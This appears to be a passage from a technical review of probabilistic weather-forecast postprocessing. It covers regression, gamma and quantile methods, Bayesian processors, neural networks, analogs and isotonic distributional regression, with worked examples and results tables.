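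The forecaster can get a whole distribution by fitting a curve for each of several thresholds, but the curves may contradict each other. Suppose α + βx is −2 + 0.1x for more than 10 mm and −4 + 0.2x for more than 20 mm. When the model forecasts 30 mm, the equations give a 73% chance of more than 10 mm and an 88% chance of more than 20 mm, which is impossible.

In 2009 Wilks solved this by putting the threshold into the equation. Gneiting presents a slightly more general form, and with one forecast and Wilks's choice of a square root it becomes

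P(Y ≤ y | x) = e^t / (1 + e^t), where t = a − bx + c√y and y ≥ 0.

If c is positive, the probability rises with y, so the probabilities for different thresholds never contradict each other. The value at y = 0 is the chance of a dry day. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and c = 1, a forecast of 5 mm gives a 38% chance of no rain and a 6.5% chance of more than 10 mm. However, b has to be the same for every threshold, and a single slope can't describe a model that is good at separating dry days from wet ones but poor at separating heavy rain from very heavy rain.

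Scheuerer and Hamill, in *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions* (2015), start from a gamma distribution, which has no negative values and a long upper tail. They shift it to the left so that part of it lies below zero, then count all of that part as the probability of no rain. If the gamma distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its shape is k = μ²/σ² and its scale is θ = σ²/μ. With a shift of δ millimetres, the forecast CDF is

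F(y) = G((y + δ)/θ) for y ≥ 0, and 0 for y < 0,

where G is the CDF of a gamma distribution with shape k and scale 1.

In the basic version, μ increases linearly with the forecast amount, and the shift stays at its climatological value. σ increases with the square root of μ, so if a heavier forecast quadruples μ, σ doubles. The table shows the effect with a shift of 2 mm.

| | μ = 6 mm, σ = 6 mm | μ = 24 mm, σ = 12 mm |
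|---|---|---|
| Chance of no rain | 28% | less than 0.1% |
| Chance of more than 10 mm | 14% | 86% |
| Chance of more than 30 mm | 0.5% | 22% |

The second distribution is wider but less lopsided, which matches what Scheuerer and Hamill found in 12 years of US data. The equations calculate its spread from the forecast amount, so they can work with a single run, although Scheuerer and Hamill tested them with the average of an 11-member ensemble. They then added the ensemble's spread, a curved relation between forecast and outcome, and several other refinements. Together these raised skill relative to climatology by only about 0.01 to 0.015, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. The curved relation helped most, because at long lead times very high rain forecasts are less trustworthy than moderate ones.

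The tail of the distribution is the hardest part to check. When Scheuerer and Hamill compared fitted climatological distributions with observed rain at West Palm Beach and Phoenix, the largest amounts departed quite strongly from the fitted curve, though mostly within the range expected from chance. Twelve years of data were too few to tell whether the assumed tail was right. A fitted gamma distribution will give a probability for 100 mm at a station that has never recorded it, but that probability depends heavily on the assumed shape. In dry places, most cases are zeros and contain little information about amounts, so for the driest grid points Scheuerer and Hamill added cases from neighbouring ones.

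### Fitting quantiles directly

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. It fits a separate line for each quantile:

q_α(x) = a_α + b_α x.

For the 0.9 quantile, the forecaster chooses the line that minimises the quantile score over the past cases. Each degree an outcome lies above the line adds 0.9 to the score, and each degree below adds 0.1. The best line has about a tenth of the outcomes above it. Repeating this for the 0.1, 0.2 and other quantiles gives points along the CDF. The lines can have different slopes, so the spread and skew of the distribution can change with the forecast.

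Because the forecaster fits the lines separately, they can cross. Suppose the median is −1 + x and the 0.9 quantile is 3 + 0.7x, where x is the forecast. For a forecast of 5°C these give 4°C and 6.5°C, which are in the right order. For a forecast of 15°C they give 14°C and 13.5°C, so the temperature would have a 90% chance of staying below 13.5°C but only a 50% chance of staying below 14°C, which is impossible. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere. The crossing does no harm if it lies far outside the range of forecasts, but with little data or many predictors it can fall within that range.

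Forecasters can sort the quantiles into increasing order after fitting, or fit all the lines together with the constraint that they don't cross. Sorting always produces a valid distribution, but crossing may mean that one of the lines was badly estimated, which sorting doesn't correct. If the true quantiles follow curves, the straight lines will be miscalibrated for some forecasts even where they don't cross.

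Quantile regression also needs more data because it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. With 100 past nights, only about ten outcomes lie above the 0.9 line and about one above the 0.99 line. A regression that assumes normal errors uses all 100 nights to estimate every quantile, which is an advantage if the errors are normal. Quantile regression gives no probabilities beyond its outermost lines, so someone who needs the chance of a more extreme outcome has to assume a shape for the tail.

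### Combining a forecast with climatology

All the methods so far are fitted to pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but stations often have weather records much longer than the archive of forecasts. In *Bayesian Processor of Output*, Krzysztofowicz gives the example of predicting August rain with ten years of observations and four years of output from the current model. The observations cover 310 days, but only 124 of those days have a matching forecast, and MOS would not use the other 186.

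The Bayesian processor uses both. From the long record, the forecaster estimates g(y), the climatological density of the outcome. From the pairs, the forecaster estimates f(x | y), which describes the forecasts that the model has tended to give before an outcome of y. Bayes' theorem combines them:

density of y given x = f(x | y) g(y) / κ(x),

where κ(x) is the overall density of the forecast value x and makes the total probability equal to 1.

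For a yes-or-no event, the calculation is simple with odds. If it rains on 20% of August days, the odds of rain are 1 to 4. If the model's forecast value is six times as common before wet days as before dry ones, the odds are multiplied by six to become 6 to 4, and the chance of rain is 60%.

For the frost example, with lows averaging 5°C, the Bayesian processor gives N(2.6, 1.8²), the same as regression. The two methods differ when the short archive is unrepresentative. If its years were 2°C warmer than the long record, regression on those years would turn a forecast of 3°C into a mean of 3°C and a 4.7% chance of frost. The processor would use the long record for the climatology and still give a 7.3% chance of frost.

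That is an improvement only if the warm years happened by chance. If the climate has warmed, the long record describes weather that has become less common, and the short archive may represent current conditions better. The method also requires the relation between outcomes and forecasts to stay the same, so a new version of the model can make f(x | y) wrong.

Weather variables are rarely all normally distributed, so Krzysztofowicz uses a meta-Gaussian model. It converts each variable to a normal scale by matching quantiles, does the calculation there and converts the answer back. Each variable can then have any distribution, but the model assumes that the converted variables are jointly normal. If forecasts and outcomes are linked more closely in extreme weather than on ordinary days, the model can miss this even when it describes each variable perfectly. *Relative Skills of Two PQPF Mechanisms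 for Postprocessing Medium-Term Precipitation Forecast* (Zhang, Scheuerer and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for rain that also allows for dry days.

Krzysztofowicz's paper presents the theory and a plan to compare the processor with the US weather service's MOS forecasts, but has no results. The paper's argument for the processor is that it uses extra climatological data, which should help most when the forecast archive is short and the climate has been stable.

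## What do neural networks add?

With regression, the forecaster chooses the form of the equations and uses the archive only to fit the coefficients. A neural network also learns much of the form from the archive, so it can combine dozens of predictors without anyone deciding in advance how they interact. In the experiments below, neural networks outperform good regression methods by between 1% and 5%.

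### From an equation to a network

A network consists of nodes arranged in layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results together with a constant. In the layers between input and output, each node then alters its sum, often by replacing a negative value with zero. The last layer combines these values into the outputs, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.

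Replacing negative sums with zero allows a correction to apply on some nights and not on others. Suppose a model is 3°C too warm at a valley station on clear, calm nights, but right when it is cloudy or windy. If c is the fraction of the sky covered by cloud and v is the wind speed in metres per second, a node could calculate

h = max(0, 1 − c − v/4).

The value of h is 1 on a clear, calm night, 0.5 on a clear night with a wind of 2 m/s, and 0 on any overcast night. A forecast mean of x − 3h then corrects the error only when it occurs. A linear regression on x, c and v would change the forecast by the same amount for each extra tenth of cloud, whatever the wind speed.

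The network starts with random weights. A training program calculates forecasts for a small batch of past cases, scores them, and works out how the score would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this with other batches many thousands of times.

In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) trained a neural network to output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution by minimising the CRPS. Meteorologists now call this kind of model a distributional regression network. The predictors were the average and spread of 18 variables from ECMWF's ensemble, such as cloud cover and soil moisture, along with the station's position and altitude. Rasp and Lerch tested two-day temperature forecasts for German stations in 2016, after training on either one year of data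 or nine.

| Method | CRPS, trained on 2015 | CRPS, trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Regression on temperature, one equation for all stations | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Regression on temperature, fitted at each station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Regression with more predictors, fitted at each station | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Network with more predictors | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Network with more predictors and station-specific numbers | 0.82 | 0.78 |

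The best network beat the best regression by about 3%. It was significantly better at 30% of stations and significantly worse at no more than 2%. When Rasp and Lerch used only the ensemble's temperature forecasts as predictors, adding a layer of nodes did not improve on a linear equation, so the network's advantage depended on having other predictors to combine.

A later variant keeps more of the old regression. In *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025), the network calculates four coefficients for equations like those of ensemble model output statistics. The equations give the mean and standard deviation, but the coefficients can change from one forecast to the next.

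### How one network serves many stations and lead times

The method in the last row of the table uses a station embedding, a compromise between fitting each station separately and pooling them all. Each station gets a short list of numbers that go into the network as extra predictors. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network's weights. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* compares the numbers to station-specific notes on how to correct the forecast.

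If the valley station is always colder than the model forecasts, training adjusts the station's numbers to lower the mean of the forecast distribution. The stations share all the other weights, so a station with few very cold nights in its record can benefit from those at other stations. Rasp and Lerch used two numbers per station. *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model* (Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad, 2023) used eight for each of 183 Norwegian stations, 1,464 in all. A new station needs a record of its own before training can give it numbers.

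At coastal and offshore sites in Germany, methods fitted separately to each station tended to beat the network shared across stations, especially with only one year of training data. Rasp and Lerch think the errors there are so specific to each site that a local fit captures them more easily.

A network can handle lead times in a similar way, with the number of hours ahead as another predictor. Landry and colleagues tried this and an embedding for lead time, and found that training one network for all lead times improved the forecasts. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Mihalina, 2026) reports similar results for temperatures at 122 European stations, with one year of training data. The CRPS was 0.949 for a network shared by all stations and lead times, 0.957 for separate networks for each station, and 0.965 for separate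 networks for each lead time. The networks also differed somewhat in design, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

### Bernstein quantile networks

A distributional regression network still requires the forecaster to choose a shape, such as the normal distribution. Bremnes (2020), in *Ensemble Postprocessing Using Quantile Function Regression*, avoided this by having the network produce a quantile function, which gives the forecast value for every probability τ between 0 and 1:

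Q(τ | x) = Σ αⱼ(x) · C(d, j) · τʲ · (1 − τ)ᵈ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, d.

The network calculates the coefficients α₀, …, α_d from the predictors x. The rest of each term is a fixed curve called a Bernstein polynomial, in which C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from d. Each curve is largest in one part of the distribution, so changing its coefficient mainly moves the quantiles there. If the coefficients never decrease from α₀ to α_d, the quantiles can't cross.

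Suppose the degree d is 2 and the coefficients for tonight's minimum temperature are −4, 2 and 5°C. The median is then 1.3°C, the 0.1 quantile is −2.8°C and the 0.9 quantile is 4.4°C. The chance of frost is 37%. The distribution stretches further below the median than above it, whereas a normal distribution is always symmetric. Bremnes used a degree of 8, which allows much more varied shapes.

Bremnes tested the method on wind forecasts 60 hours ahead at 125 Norwegian stations, using all 51 members of ECMWF's ensemble as predictors. The network's quantile score was 0.92% better than that of a flexible form of quantile regression fitted at each station, and the network did better at 72% of stations. Its design made little difference, as the best score among 264 versions was only about 1.3% better than the worst.

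A Bernstein distribution cannot extend beyond its first and last coefficients. In the example, it gives no chance of a temperature below −4°C or above 5°C. Bremnes advises caution with extreme quantiles for this reason. Extreme quantiles also contribute little to the average quantile score, so training does little to improve their accuracy. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) changes the training score to make accuracy more even across quantiles. On artificial data with known distributions, its network recovered distributions that linear quantile regression and networks predicting only a mean and variance could not.

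The network can also divide the possible outcomes into bins and give each a probability. When Rasp and Lerch tried this for temperature, the forecasts were only about as good as the raw ensemble. If the normal distribution fits well, using it means the network doesn't have to learn the distribution's shape.

*Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (Schulz and Lerch, 2021) compared all three kinds of network output with five other methods at 175 German stations. All eight methods gave calibrated forecasts, but the networks scored significantly better than the rest. The networks used dozens of additional weather variables, while three of the other methods used only the gust forecasts. In the paper's Bernstein version, the network produces the steps between successive coefficients and a final function forces every step to be positive, so the quantiles cannot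 cross.

### Temperature from a single run

The German and Norwegian experiments used ensembles, but the same networks can work with a single run. Landry and colleagues tried several on their Canadian temperature forecasts for 1,066 stations, up to ten days ahead. They trained the networks on forecasts from 2019 and 2020 and tested them on January to November 2021, which included the extreme cold in Texas that February.

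| Method | Average CRPS | Reduction from first row |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution based on past errors | 1.921 | |
| Linear regression | 1.700 | 11.5% |
| Neural networks, several versions | 1.622–1.635 | 14.9–15.6% |

Regression accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement over the raw ensemble. The share was similar in Germany, where regression on temperature at each station was compared with the best network. The networks improved the regression's score by another 4 to 5%, or less than 0.1°C. A service that now issues only the corrected value and its average error would therefore get most of the benefit from regression, which it could fit in an afternoon.

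The networks' advantage over regression also shrank at long lead times, probably because the run contains less information about the weather by then. Details such as the forecast cloud cover for a night ten days away are too unreliable to help much.

The networks were better calibrated than the first method, but too many outcomes still fell in the outermost bins of the histogram. This matters most to users who act on small probabilities. Landry and colleagues gave the networks no ensemble information in this comparison, though they separately tested the effect of adding ensemble members.

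Bremnes and colleagues applied Bernstein networks to single runs from several models, including Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model. They trained the networks on data from 2021 and tested them on data from 2022, with forecasts up to 60 hours ahead. Postprocessing lowered the CRPS for temperature by up to about 50% for the global models, and by less for a regional model with a 2.5-km grid, which already had smaller systematic errors.

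Part of the 50% improvement comes from issuing a distribution instead of a single number. If a single-number forecast's errors are normal with a mean of zero, putting the right distribution around it lowers the CRPS by 29% without changing the number. Bremnes and colleagues didn't compare their network with a regression, so their experiment can't show how much of the improvement required a network. It does show that the method works on a machine-learning model's output as well as a physics-based one's.

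### Hourly rain from a single run

The station networks use the forecast at one point. For rain, the surrounding area matters too, because a model may put a storm in slightly the wrong place. Hamill used a type of network developed for images, which can take a whole map as input. The forecasts came from GRAF, The Weather Company's global model, which has grid points about 4 km apart over the United States. From one GRAF run, the network produces a distribution of hourly rainfall at each grid point, up to 48 hours ahead.

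Hamill trained the network on square patches about 400 km wide. Each patch has seven layers of data:

- the square root of the run's hourly rainfall, which keeps a few very heavy amounts from dominating
- the height of the ground relative to its surroundings
- the average humidity of the air column
- the rainfall layer multiplied by the height layer, and the rainfall layer multiplied by the humidity layer
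- the slope of the ground from west to east, and from south to north.

The humidity data comes from a US government model because The Weather Company hadn't archived GRAF's, so the system uses more than one model run.

The network first passes small filters over the patch, each combining a point with its immediate neighbours. It then halves the resolution and repeats both steps until the grid has shrunk from 96 by 96 points to 6 by 6. Each value then summarises an area wide enough to show features such as a band of moist air coming off the ocean. The second half of the network restores the resolution step by step, adding back detail from the earlier layers. Components called attention gates control how much of this detail is added at each point, and in practice they mostly block it over dry, featureless areas.

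At each grid point, the network gives six numbers. They are the probability of no rain, p₀, the shape and scale of two gamma distributions, and a weight w that divides the remaining probability between them. The forecast CDF is

F(y) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) [w G₁(y) + (1 − w) G₂(y)] for y ≥ 0,

where G₁ is the CDF for light rain and G₂ the one for heavy rain. Suppose p₀ is 0.6 and w is 0.8, the light-rain distribution has shape 1 and scale 1 mm, and the heavy-rain distribution has shape 2 and scale 4 mm. The chance of more than 1 mm in the hour is then 20%, and the chance of more than 5 mm is 5.4%. Almost all of the 5.4% comes from the second distribution, so the network can raise the risk of a downpour with little effect on the odds of drizzle.

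Hamill trained the network by maximum likelihood. A dry hour adds −log p₀ to the penalty, and a wet hour adds the negative logarithm of the density at the observed amount. Hamill chose this over the CRPS because the CRPS of a mixture of two gamma distributions has no simple formula, and approximating it for every point in every patch would take too long.

The observed amounts come from a US analysis that combines radar, rain gauges and satellites, and is less reliable where mountains block the radar. Hamill trained a separate network for each month and every third hour of lead time. Each was trained on data from four 60-day periods in the previous two years, with extra patches from rainy areas. To save time, Hamill started training for longer lead times with the weights from shorter ones.

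The baseline uses the same run without any learning. For each threshold, such as 5 mm, it marks each grid point 1 if the run exceeds the threshold there and 0 otherwise. It then averages these marks over the surrounding area, with less weight on distant points. The averaging has a standard deviation of about 65 km for the first 12 hours and about 110 km after 30 hours. Hamill chose the widths that scored best in 2025, the same year used for the comparison, which gave the baseline a small advantage.

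Both methods gave generally reliable probabilities in the four months tested, but the network gave high probabilities of heavier rain more often. Its advantage was largest over the roughest tenth of the terrain. For more than 5 mm of rain in an hour, its skill there relative to climatology was roughly 0.10 to 0.20, or 25–55% higher than the baseline's, depending on lead time. On smoother ground the two methods were closer in skill, and both fell below 0.10 by 48 hours. The network's advantage was smaller for lighter rain.

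For a storm in Washington State, the run forecast heavier rain over the mountains than over the sea, but the baseline put the highest probability of rain above 0.25 mm offshore. The baseline treats 0.3 mm and 10 mm alike, because it marks both as 1. The network's highest probabilities followed the mountains more closely.

The baseline had no information about terrain or humidity, and Hamill didn't test a regression that did, so this comparison doesn't show that the task required a neural network. Hamill also didn't compare the network with an ensemble. The published scores stop at 5 mm an hour, so they are little evidence of how well the network forecasts the amounts that cause flash floods. Hamill shows a forecast for the Alps from the network trained on American data, but didn't check any European forecasts against observations.

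### Narrower distributions, lower coverage

Postprocessing usually widens an ensemble's overly narrow distributions. Baran and Mihalina tried to limit this by training their networks on

CRPS + 0.006 × (width of the central 96% interval).

They trained five networks on 2017 ECMWF ensemble forecasts, with and without the penalty, and tested them on 2018 forecasts. The penalty made the intervals 8.2–12.5% narrower and slightly improved the CRPS in every case. For the network with the best CRPS, the average width fell from 6.6°C to 6.0°C, but the share of outcomes inside the interval fell from 94.4% to 92.2%, further below the intended 96.2%.

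The added penalty means the training score is no longer proper. A network that already had the right mean and standard deviation for normally distributed outcomes could lower its expected penalty by predicting a standard deviation about 8% too small. Its 96.2% intervals would then contain about 94.2% of outcomes. Baran and Mihalina found similar changes, so the narrower intervals may mostly result from the penalty rewarding overconfidence. An 8% error in the standard deviation is hard to detect from the CRPS because it makes the score only about 0.2% worse.

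That can't explain why the CRPS improved. In four of the five networks it improved on the training data too, even though the versions without the penalty were trained to minimise that score, so their training must have stopped short of the best fit. Baran and Mihalina suggest that the penalty pushes the network towards a better mean, which would be a real gain. But four of the five networks already had too few outcomes inside their intervals before the penalty was added. By the standard of sharpness subject to calibration, they needed wider distributions or better means, and the penalty encourages narrower distributions.

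### Data needs and opacity

Neural networks benefit more from extra training data than simple regressions do. In the German experiment, going from one year of training data to nine lowered the best network's CRPS by 5%, while the CRPS of the temperature-only regressions barely changed. One year can still be enough if the network is trained on many stations, as it was in Germany and Norway. But a year at 537 stations isn't equivalent to 537 independent years, because nearby stations have similar weather and often the same forecast errors.

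Networks can also fit chance patterns in the training data. Researchers guard against this by holding back some past cases and stopping the training when the score on those cases no longer improves. They also train several networks from different random starting weights and average the results. In Bremnes's experiment, up to 0.22% of the forecasts from a single network had crossing quantiles, and averaging ten networks removed all of them. The ten networks took about 50 times as long to train as the quantile regression, but still only around 11 minutes on a desktop processor.

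The archive also has to contain the right variables. Hamill had several years of GRAF's hourly rainfall but no long record of its winds or humidity, which might have improved the forecasts. The company began saving more variables in March 2026. A service that wants to use a network in a few years therefore has to decide now which variables to save.

A neural network's opacity is harder to fix. A forecaster can work out what a regression slope of 0.8 will do to any forecast, but none of the 7,217 weights in Bremnes's network means much alone. One way to examine such a network is to shuffle one predictor among the test cases and see how much the CRPS worsens. When Rasp and Lerch did this, the most important predictors after the temperature forecast included the station's altitude and the amount of sunlight reaching the ground. Humidity about 1.5 km up also mattered, and the network seemed to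 use it as a stand-in for cloud. These results make physical sense, but shuffling can't fully separate the effects of predictors that vary together.

Other methods estimate how much each predictor contributed to a particular forecast. A forecaster could use them to find out why the chance of frost jumped overnight. But these methods explain forecasts the network has already made, and are less useful for predicting how it will handle inputs unlike any in its training data. Vannitsem and colleagues warn that deep networks can produce unexpected results.

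## How can a distribution be built directly from similar past forecasts?

A forecaster can also look up what happened after similar forecasts, without using equations. If the model gives 2°C for tonight, and frost followed 30 of the 100 past forecasts closest to 2°C, the chance of frost is 30%. The 100 outcomes also give the rest of the distribution, including any lopsidedness. The forecaster still has to decide which past forecasts count as similar and how many to use.

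### Analogs

Meteorologists call a past case that resembles the present one an analog. Hamill and Whitaker (2006), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Based on Reforecast Analogs*, explain why analogs would give exact probabilities under ideal conditions. If the climate never changed and a forecaster had an endless archive from one unchanging model, the archive would contain many forecasts nearly identical to today's. The share of them followed by frost would be, by definition, the conditional probability of frost. A better model would produce narrower distributions that were still calibrated.

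Real archives are far too short for this if "identical" refers to a whole weather map, because the map has to match in many places at once. If one day in ten were a good match in any one region, and ten regions varied independently, all ten would match once in 10 billion days, or about 27 million years. A global model has millions of grid points and several variables at each. Hamill and Whitaker say that even billions of years of forecasts might not include many close matches.

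Forecasters therefore match only the part of the forecast that matters for the place in question. Hamill and Whitaker did this for daily rain in the United States. They used reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates that a centre makes afterwards with a fixed version of its model. Theirs covered every day from 1979 to 2003. For each small region, they followed these steps:

1. Take the forecast rain at 16 grid points, about 250 km apart, in and around the region.
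2. Compare it with the forecasts for the same region in the other 24 years, using only dates within 45 days of the same time of year. This leaves 2,184 candidates.
3. Keep the 10 to 75 dates with the smallest root-mean-square difference from today's forecast.
4. Look up how much rain fell on those dates at points 32 km apart, and count how often it exceeded each threshold.

The last step also adds local detail that the coarse model can't produce, such as heavier rain on one side of a mountain. Hamill and Whitaker matched the average of a 15-member ensemble, but the steps would be the same for a single run. The table gives the Brier skill relative to climatology.

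| Method | Over 2.5 mm, day 1 | Over 2.5 mm, day 3 | Over 25 mm, day 1 | Over 25 mm, day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting ensemble members | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Analogs | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Logistic regression | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Analogs matched by rank, then smoothed | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Analogs and logistic regression both improved greatly on the raw ensemble, by similar amounts. The long archive seems to have mattered more than the choice of method. A practical advantage of analogs is that one set of dates gives consistent probabilities for every threshold, whereas separate logistic curves for 10 mm and 20 mm can contradict each other.

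Matching can introduce a bias. Light rain is more common than heavy rain, so the closest matches to a forecast of 20 mm are more often slightly below 20 mm than slightly above it. The basic method therefore gave probabilities of rain that were too low at short lead times. Hamill and Whitaker reduced this bias by comparing ranks, so the 50th wettest forecast in the archive matches the 49th and the 51st equally well. Matching on more variables doesn't always help. When they added temperature and wind, skill for 2.5 mm on day 1 fell from 0.40 to 0.38, because the closest dates overall were no longer the closest for rain.

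Using more analogs reduces sampling error but brings in days that resemble today less. With 25 analogs, an estimate of a true 10% chance has a standard error of 6 percentage points. With 200, the standard error is about 2 points. Choosing the number is hardest for unusual forecasts, which have few close matches.

The Hong Kong Observatory uses analogs with ECMWF's single run to forecast daily rain up to nine days ahead. *Analogue Forecast System for Daily Precipitation Prediction Using Autoencoder Feature Extraction* (Tsoi, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that compares 60 maps, covering ten variables at six heights. A neural network called an autoencoder first compresses each map into a list of numbers that retains its main patterns. The system then finds the 25 most similar days since 1979, all within two months of the same time of year.

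The Hong Kong system compares today's forecast with reconstructions of past weather rather than with past forecasts, so it can't account for the model's own errors. If the run is too moist, the system will find days that really were that moist. It also reduces the 25 rainfall amounts to a weighted average and issues a single category, such as "heavy", although the 25 amounts could serve as a forecast distribution.

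### Letting the order of the forecasts decide

When the forecast is a single number, its place in the order of past forecasts can replace the choice of how many neighbours to use. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting introduced a method for this in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*. ("Isotonic" means order-preserving.) Walz and colleagues named the version for a single forecast value EasyUQ. The method assumes only that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of exceeding any threshold. In terms of the CDF,

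if x ≤ x′, then F(y | x) ≥ F(y | x′) for every y.

Suppose the archive has five forecasts, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5°C, and the outcomes were 2, 1, 4, 3 and 6°C. To find the chance of 3.5°C or less, the method marks each case 1 if its outcome was at or below 3.5°C and 0 otherwise. The marks are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. As probabilities, these would make 3.5°C or less impossible after a forecast of 3°C but certain after a forecast of 4°C. This breaks the assumption that the probability never rises as the forecast rises, so the method pools those two cases and gives both their average. The probabilities become 1, 1, ½, ½, 0.

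This procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. One merger can lead to another. Marks of 0, 0, 1 first become 0, ½, ½, which still rises, so all three cases join one pool and get ⅓. The full solution also has a formula. If the forecasts are in increasing order, then

F(y | xⱼ) = min over k ≤ j of [ max over l ≥ j of (average of marks k to l) ].

For the forecast of 3°C and the threshold of 3.5°C, the highest averages starting from the first, second and third cases are ¾, ⅔ and ½. The smallest is ½, the same as the result from pooling.

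Repeating the procedure at every threshold gives whole distributions. The marks change only at the five outcomes, so a few rows are enough:

| Threshold | Marks for forecasts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 to just under 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 to just under 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 to just under 4 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, ½, ½, 0 |
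| 4 to just under 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 6 and above | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The third number in each pooled row gives the CDF for a forecast of 3°C. It is 0 below 3°C, ½ from 3°C up to 4°C, and 1 from 4°C upward, so the distribution puts half its probability on 3°C and half on 4°C. A forecast of 4°C has the same distribution. Forecasts of 1°C and 2°C both have half their probability on 1°C and half on 2°C, and a forecast of 5°C has all of it on 6°C.

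For a new forecast that falls between two old ones, EasyUQ interpolates between their CDFs. For a forecast of 2.5°C, it assigns a probability of one quarter to each of 1, 2, 3 and 4°C. For any forecast above 5°C, it reuses the distribution for 5°C, which puts all the probability on 6°C based on a single past case. Larger archives reduce this problem, but they still contain few similar cases to pool for the highest and lowest forecasts, and the method never assigns probability to values outside the range of past outcomes.

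Only the order of the forecasts affects the pools, so they would be the same if the five forecasts had been 10, 20, 30, 40 and 500. A model that is always 5°C too warm therefore needs no separate correction.

### The best fit, and its limits

At each threshold, pooling gives the probabilities with the lowest Brier score on the archive among those that respect the order. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds, so the resulting distributions also have the lowest CRPS possible under that constraint. In the example, every forecast was 1°C off, so the single-value forecasts have a CRPS of 1, compared with an average of 0.2 for the distributions.

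*Isotonic Distributional Regression* proves that the same solution is also optimal on the archive under every proper score for threshold probabilities and a very broad class of scores for quantiles. A grower who acts at a 10% chance of frost and a wind-farm owner who needs the 0.25 quantile would both get the best order-preserving fit from it. With normal regression, the forecaster instead has to choose between maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS, and the choice can change the forecasts. The isotonic distributions are also threshold-calibrated on the archive, because each probability is the observed frequency in its own pool.

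These results hold for the archive, but new cases will score worse. The 0.2 in the example is optimistic because the last case was scored against a distribution made only of its own outcome, which guaranteed a perfect score. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) shows that, when the order assumption holds, the part of the CRPS due to estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of cases. An archive eight times as long therefore reduces it to about a quarter. A regression with the right bell curve and equation would reduce it to about an eighth, so a forecaster who knows the shape of the errors benefits from using it.

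Walz and colleagues compared EasyUQ with a normal distribution of constant spread around ECMWF's single forecast. For upper-air temperature three days ahead, averaged over 2,048 grid points, the CRPS was 0.998 for the single forecast, 0.748 for the normal distribution and 0.736 for EasyUQ. EasyUQ improved little on the normal distribution because temperature errors are close to normal. For daily rain at Frankfurt airport one day ahead, the CRPS was 1.125 mm for the single forecast, 1.013 mm for a normal distribution with the probability below zero moved to zero, and 0.732 mm for EasyUQ, which was slightly better than ECMWF's raw ensemble. EasyUQ needed no special treatment for dry days, because the zeros in the archive give it the right probability at zero. Fitting the rain distributions and applying them to two years of forecasts took less than a tenth of a second.

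The order assumption fails when the spread of outcomes changes a lot with the forecast. Suppose outcomes follow N(0, 1²) after a forecast of 0°C and N(2, 3²) after a forecast of 2°C. The chance of −4°C or lower is 2.3% after the warmer forecast but only 0.003% after the colder one. EasyUQ can't represent this, because it requires the colder forecast to have at least as high a chance of extreme cold. If the standard deviations are 2°C and 2.2°C instead, the two CDFs cross only at −20°C, where both probabilities are negligible. Walz and colleagues consider this second situation typical. They add that methods that enforce the order tend to do better than those that don't, even when the assumption is slightly wrong.

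Isotonic distributional regression can also use several predictors, such as forecasts from two models. It then orders two cases only if one has values at least as high as the other's on every predictor. Forecasts of (3, 5) and (4, 6) are comparable, but (3, 5) and (4, 4) are not, so the method doesn't constrain their distributions relative to each other. Each added predictor leaves fewer comparable pairs. If no two cases are comparable, the method pools nothing and gives each past forecast a distribution consisting only of its own outcome, which fits the archive perfectly but is useless for new forecasts.

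### Bunched PIT values

EasyUQ distributions place all their probability at past outcomes, so their CDFs rise in steps. In the example, any outcome between 3°C and 4°C after a forecast of 3°C has a PIT value of exactly ½. In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) found that these steps make PIT values cluster at simple fractions in larger archives too. They applied EasyUQ to three-day wind forecasts from an AI weather model and tested it on data from 2020. A PIT histogram with 17 bins looked nearly flat, but one with 100 bins had tall spikes at ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼ and ¾. The same spikes appeared in a simulation with two million PIT values.

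The sizes of the pools explain the spikes. When a new forecast falls within a pool, its PIT value is a whole number divided by the number of cases in the pool. Any pool with an even number of cases can give ½, but a pool can give 1/7 only if its size is a multiple of seven. If the pool sizes vary widely, a fraction with denominator q in its lowest terms occurs with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/q. In the simulation, only about 1% of new cases fell between pools, where PIT values aren't restricted to these fractions.

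Earlier studies mostly reported that isotonic forecasts were well calibrated, probably because their histograms had only 10 to 20 bins. Those reports were roughly right, since the spikes largely cancel within bins that wide.

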